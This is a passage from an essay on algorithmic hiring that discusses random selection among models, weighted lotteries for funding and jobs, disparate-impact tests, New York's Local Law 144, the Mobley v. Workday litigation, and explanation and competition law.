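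Auditors would also have to test each model separately. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues show that some kinds of fairness are preserved when decisions are made by a model chosen at random from a group. If every model in the group accepts men and women at equal rates, so will the random choice among them. The same is true if every model accepts qualified men and qualified women at equal rates.

Using more than one model can make the share of accepted people who are qualified differ between men and women, even if that share is the same for both sexes under each model. Suppose one model accepts 80 men and 20 women, and half of those accepted from each sex are qualified. Another accepts 20 men and 80 women, and 90% of those accepted from each sex are qualified. If an employer uses each model half the time, 58% of the men it accepts will be qualified, compared with 82% of the women.

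A random draw between models can also look fair when the models are not. If one model accepts only women and another accepts only men, an even draw between them gives both sexes the same chance. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues count this as equal treatment and show that mixing unfair models can be more accurate than using any single fair one. In one invented example, the mixture is right 75% of the time and the best fair model 50%. Still, every man turned away by the mixture of women-only and men-only models is rejected because of his sex, and an auditor who looked only at overall acceptance rates would not notice this.

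Choosing a model at random makes a system harder to game. If an employer draws from several models, an applicant has to learn about all of them, and she can be confident of success only if she does well enough on most of them.

### A lottery with a published rule

Research funders already hold partial lotteries and explain them publicly, including New Zealand's Health Research Council, the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy, according to Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*. Several funders say a lottery saves time because reviewers no longer have to argue over tiny differences between proposals of similar quality. Supporters also say it makes results less arbitrary near the cut-off, encourages riskier research and reduces the effect of reviewers' biases.

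Most funders fund the best proposals, reject the worst, and give everything in between an equal chance. Goldberg and colleagues show that this only moves the problem to the edges of the middle group. In their example, a funder has two awards for eight proposals. One proposal wins outright, and two others each have a 50% chance of the second award. If a single reviewer gives a fourth proposal one more point, it joins the lottery. Its chance rises from zero to one in three, and the chances of the other two fall to one in three. In data from the Swiss funder and two computer science conferences, changing one review by one point could alter a proposal's chance by more than 0.3 under existing designs.

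They recommend a lottery in which the chance of success rises steadily with the score. The funder multiplies each score by a fixed number, then adds or subtracts the same amount for everyone so that the chances add up to the number of awards. Results below 0 count as no chance, and results above 1 count as certain success. With four candidates and two awards, the rule might be to double the score and subtract 0.6. A candidate with a score of 0.4 would have a 20% chance, and one with 0.7 an 80% chance. Anyone at 0.3 or below would fail, and anyone at 0.8 or above would succeed.

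If employers adopted such a rule, it would largely combine variety with general justification. The rule covers every applicant, including people the employer has never met, and each of them could learn her score, her chance and the reason for using a lottery. It would also reduce repeated exclusion if each employer made its own draw. An applicant with a 20% chance at each of ten employers would have about an 11% chance of being rejected by all of them, whereas with a shared cut-off of 0.5 all ten would reject her.

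The lottery needs a good reason, though. Saving reviewers' time is a weak one for an employer whose software has already done the sorting. A better reason is that the evidence doesn't show which applicants are stronger. Some funders use lotteries on this basis, estimating a range for the quality of each proposal and drawing lots where the ranges overlap. Goldberg and colleagues found that these lotteries were among the unstable ones, but they think the two approaches can be combined. The lottery that Jain, Creel and Wilson based on disagreement between models works in a similar way and would let an employer tell a rejected applicant that equally good models had disagreed about her.

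An employer would also have to justify the score itself. A lottery weighted by shoelace colour could have a clear published rule and still make no sense. If a shared model wrongly gives a Williams graduate a score of 0.2, she has no chance under the rule above at any of the ten employers, however many times they draw.

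## What the law can reach

If every employer's software rejected a Williams College graduate because of an accident in the training data, the graduate would probably have no claim under US employment law. Private employers can generally reject people for any reason the law does not forbid, even an arbitrary one. The short list of forbidden reasons includes race, sex, religion, disability and being 40 or older, but not where someone went to college.

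The law also examines each rejection separately, so if ten employers reject her, each answers only for its own decision. Creel and Hellman would agree that no single employer has wronged her. They object to the ten rejections taken together, which discrimination law has no way to assess.

Bommasani and colleagues (2026) explain why US agencies would struggle even to notice her case. People whom models reject everywhere may share no trait that the agencies have authority to investigate. Large employers report the make-up of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission each year, but only as totals, so nobody can use them to follow one applicant from employer to employer. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to get vendors' records. Where privacy prevents this, agencies could instead monitor how long job searches last.

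### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Discrimination law covers some unintended harm. Under disparate impact theory, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it screens out many more people from one protected group than from another. An employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it. Applicants can still win if they show that a less discriminatory method would have served the employer equally well.

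Regulators start with the impact ratio, which is a group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. Suppose 120 of 200 white applicants pass a screen (60%) and 45 of 100 Black applicants do (45%). The ratio is 45 / 60 = 0.75, which is below the usual threshold of four fifths, or 0.8.

The gap must also be too large to blame on chance. The usual test divides it by the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce, and looks for a result of at least 1.96. In this example, 55% of all the applicants passed, so the result is:

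0.15 / √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/200 + 1/100)) = 2.46

With a fifth as many applicants and the same pass rates, the result would be only 1.10, and the gap could easily be luck. Failing both parts of the test gives regulators a reason to investigate a screen, but does not prove that the employer broke the law.

Federal agencies may now use disparate-impact liability less, since a 2025 executive order called for scrutiny of it. Private applicants are still suing on this basis, as lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* point out.

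### What a pooled figure hides

The test's result depends on which applicants the investigator counts together. For Black applicants, the pymetrics models pass it overall but fail it for 10.6% of the positions tested. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a vendor could recommend only men for doctor jobs and only women for nursing jobs and still have equal pass rates overall.

Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 failed both parts of the test. Some failures are expected by chance across hundreds of tests, and correcting for this left 82 positions, or 10.6%. Nearly a third of Black applicants had applied to at least one of the 82. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as applicants from the most successful group, about 11,500 more of their applications would have passed. Only 5.3% of positions failed the test for Asian applicants,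 but far more Asian people applied, and the equivalent figure is about 29,300 applications.

The games contain no obvious sign of a player's race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. The problem is probably larger than measured, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race. But the researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory model was available, so they could not say whether any employer had acted illegally.

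New York City's Local Law 144 allows the kind of pooling that hid these results. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from screening applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has calculated the tool's impact ratios within the past year. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, allows the auditor to combine data from several employers, even if they used the tool to fill different kinds of job. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it supplied some of the data or has not used the tool before.

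The Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* include an example in which a vendor supplies data from several employers. The tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, so the selection rate for Black applicants is 0.84 times the rate for white applicants. If 197 of those white applicants and 90 of those Black applicants had applied for the same job, and the tool had selected 102 and 27 of them, the ratio for that job would be 0.58. A gap that large would be very unlikely to be due to chance, but the audit would still report 0.84.

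Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a bad audit result, though other discrimination laws still apply. It also does not make the vendor responsible for getting an audit. The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An applicant who receives this notice learns that software may be used to evaluate her, but it would help her more to know whether the same software had already rejected her elsewhere.

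### Mobley v. Workday

Kyle Behm's father had to file seven complaints about a single personality test. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case before a federal court in San Francisco, may settle whether applicants can instead challenge a vendor's tool once, on behalf of everyone it assessed.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. In July 2024, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She reasoned in part that so many rejections, for such a wide range of jobs, suggested that something other than his qualifications was responsible, so she treated repeated rejection as evidence of discrimination rather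 than as a wrong in itself.

Workday says that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions. Judge Lin found it plausible that employers had delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to Workday, which could make it liable as their agent. In her view, if the software only applied criteria that the employer had chosen, Workday would be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer used to sort applicants by age.

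In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. Workday had objected that employers choose whether to switch on its AI features and that the effects would vary between employers. Lin answered that the recommendation system was itself the common policy. The same evidence could settle for everyone whether the system put older people at a disadvantage overall, just as a court can examine a national company's promotion policy even if its effects vary by region.

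The order is also relevant to the disagreement between Creel and her critics about what a chance at a job is worth. An applicant who wants the court to stop a discriminatory practice has to show only that it denied her an equal opportunity to compete. She doesn't have to show that she was qualified or would have got the job, though this may matter if she wants compensation. Hedden and Raghavan's point that the number of jobs is fixed would therefore not defeat her claim. But she still has to allege discrimination, which the Williams graduate cannot do.

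By 7 October 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). On 14 September the plaintiffs had asked Lin to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. People do not have to sign up to be members of a class, so it could include millions. The plaintiffs argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so the question of whether it discriminates has one answer. They also argue that the case is too expensive and complicated for people to bring alone, according to Hoff's *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026).

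According to Duane Morris, the plaintiffs' experts found that rejection rates were more than 18 standard deviations from the expected figure for Black applicants, and more than 15 for women. If those figures are right, chance does not explain the gaps, but they could still be small. With a million applicants in each group and pass rates of about one half, a difference of 1.3 percentage points would be 18 standard deviations. The impact ratio would be about 0.97, well above four fifths.

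Workday replied on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which draws on the two court filings, lists the three features in dispute. One compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job advertisement, another rates how well an application fits the job, and the third searches for past applicants who might suit a new vacancy. Workday says that two companies built them using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. Workday also says that most customers have never used the skills comparison, according to a Reuters report carried by Boursorama.

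Workday also asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000, saying there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages.

One of Workday's arguments resembles a comparison the pymetrics study lacked. The plaintiffs had applied to 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and to nearly 500 that had not, and they reported rejection or silence from both groups. Something other than the AI may explain many of their rejections. But most applications fail anyway, and figures the plaintiffs cite in Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) imply about one job offer for every 13 applications made through Workday in 2024. A few people's accounts of failure at both kinds of employer are not enough to establish whether the features made failure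 more likely.

Lin had not ruled on either motion by mid-November 2026 and will hear both on 9 March 2027. A higher court could still overturn her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law, but Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal it immediately.

If the plaintiffs win the right to sue as a class because they all faced the same tool, vendors will have a reason to vary their products between customers, or at least to claim to. Varying them would not necessarily help applicants. Pymetrics used more than 500 different models, and they still rejected many of the same people.

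### Where the law requires a reason

Some laws require decision-makers to give reasons to everyone, whatever group they belong to, so these laws could help a person who has no discrimination claim. Most require only an explanation of a single decision, which is less than the general justification that some philosophers think large decision-makers owe.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the ones the lender actually used, so it is not enough to say that her score was too low. But under the official commentary on the rules, the lender can name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against her, even if the factor has no obvious connection with repaying a loan.

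The same rules come closer to requiring a general justification when a lender wants its scoring system to consider age. The system must then be statistically sound, and the lender must recheck it periodically. US federal law places no general duty on employers to tell rejected applicants why they failed.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Where it permits them, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and can usually have a human review the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A company whose shared model produces scores for many deciders may therefore have to answer for those scores directly.

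In 2025 the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the credit agency had actually used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. From such an explanation, a Williams graduate could at least learn that her college had counted against her.

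The EU's AI Act treats software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. An applicant seriously affected by a decision can ask the employer to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act comes closest to requiring a general justification when it makes the software's maker document the main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the system is meant to optimise. But the maker prepares these documents for regulators, and applicants have no general right to see them.

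The Act's duties for hiring systems were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so the original date may no longer apply, depending on whether the postponement became law.

### Whether the law requires or forbids variety

These laws neither require deciders to use different models nor forbid it outright. A lender could pick a model at random for each application, as long as the reasons it gave came from that model. US law forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs because of race, but picking a model at random without regard to race would do neither. An employer would still be responsible for any disparate impact that the mix of models produced.

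Some rules make it cheaper for employers to share a model than to use different ones. In New York, an employer that is new to a tool can rely on an audit of other employers' data, but only if others already use the tool. Federal guidelines let an employer rely on another organisation's study of whether a test predicts performance, if the jobs are similar enough. An employer that used ten models might need ten audits and ten studies. There are good reasons to save employers this money, but regulators who wanted variety would have to offset the incentive to share a model.

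### Competition law and a dominant vendor

Creel and Hellman propose stopping one company's algorithms from dominating a sector, but competition law in the United States and the EU generally allows a company to be dominant. A company breaks the law if it abuses its position, for example by shutting out rivals. Rejecting the same qualified people at every firm is not that kind of abuse, and the firms that buy the software may be satisfied with it.

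Showing that a screening vendor is dominant would also be hard. In The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, the plaintiffs call Workday "a primary gateway" to the job market, and the company says it processed almost a million applications a day in 2024. But many of Workday's customers do not use its AI features, and the biggest seller of applicant tracking software has only about a tenth of the world market.

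Competition law also forbids some agreements between employers, such as those to fix wages. If ten employers agreed to reject everybody on a list, they would probably be breaking US law. If each of them separately buys the same model, all ten may reject the same people without any agreement. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that rivals who pool their data to train a vendor's model may reduce competition for workers. Research on pricing has found that shared algorithms can similarly reduce competition for customers. A case based on pooled data might succeed, but the court would ask whether employers had stopped competing, not whether anyone had been shut out of work.

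The standard measure of market concentration is a poor guide to exclusion. Regulators square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. Ten vendors with 10% each score 1,000, well below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. Yet if all ten build on the same foundation model, they may reject many of the same people. A single vendor scores 10,000, but hardly anyone might be rejected everywhere if it drew from several very different models for each application.

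Bommasani and colleagues want agencies to monitor how far employers depend on the same algorithms, and legislators to consider making vendors open their records to researchers. The EU already requires online platforms with at least 45 million EU users to open their records to researchers.
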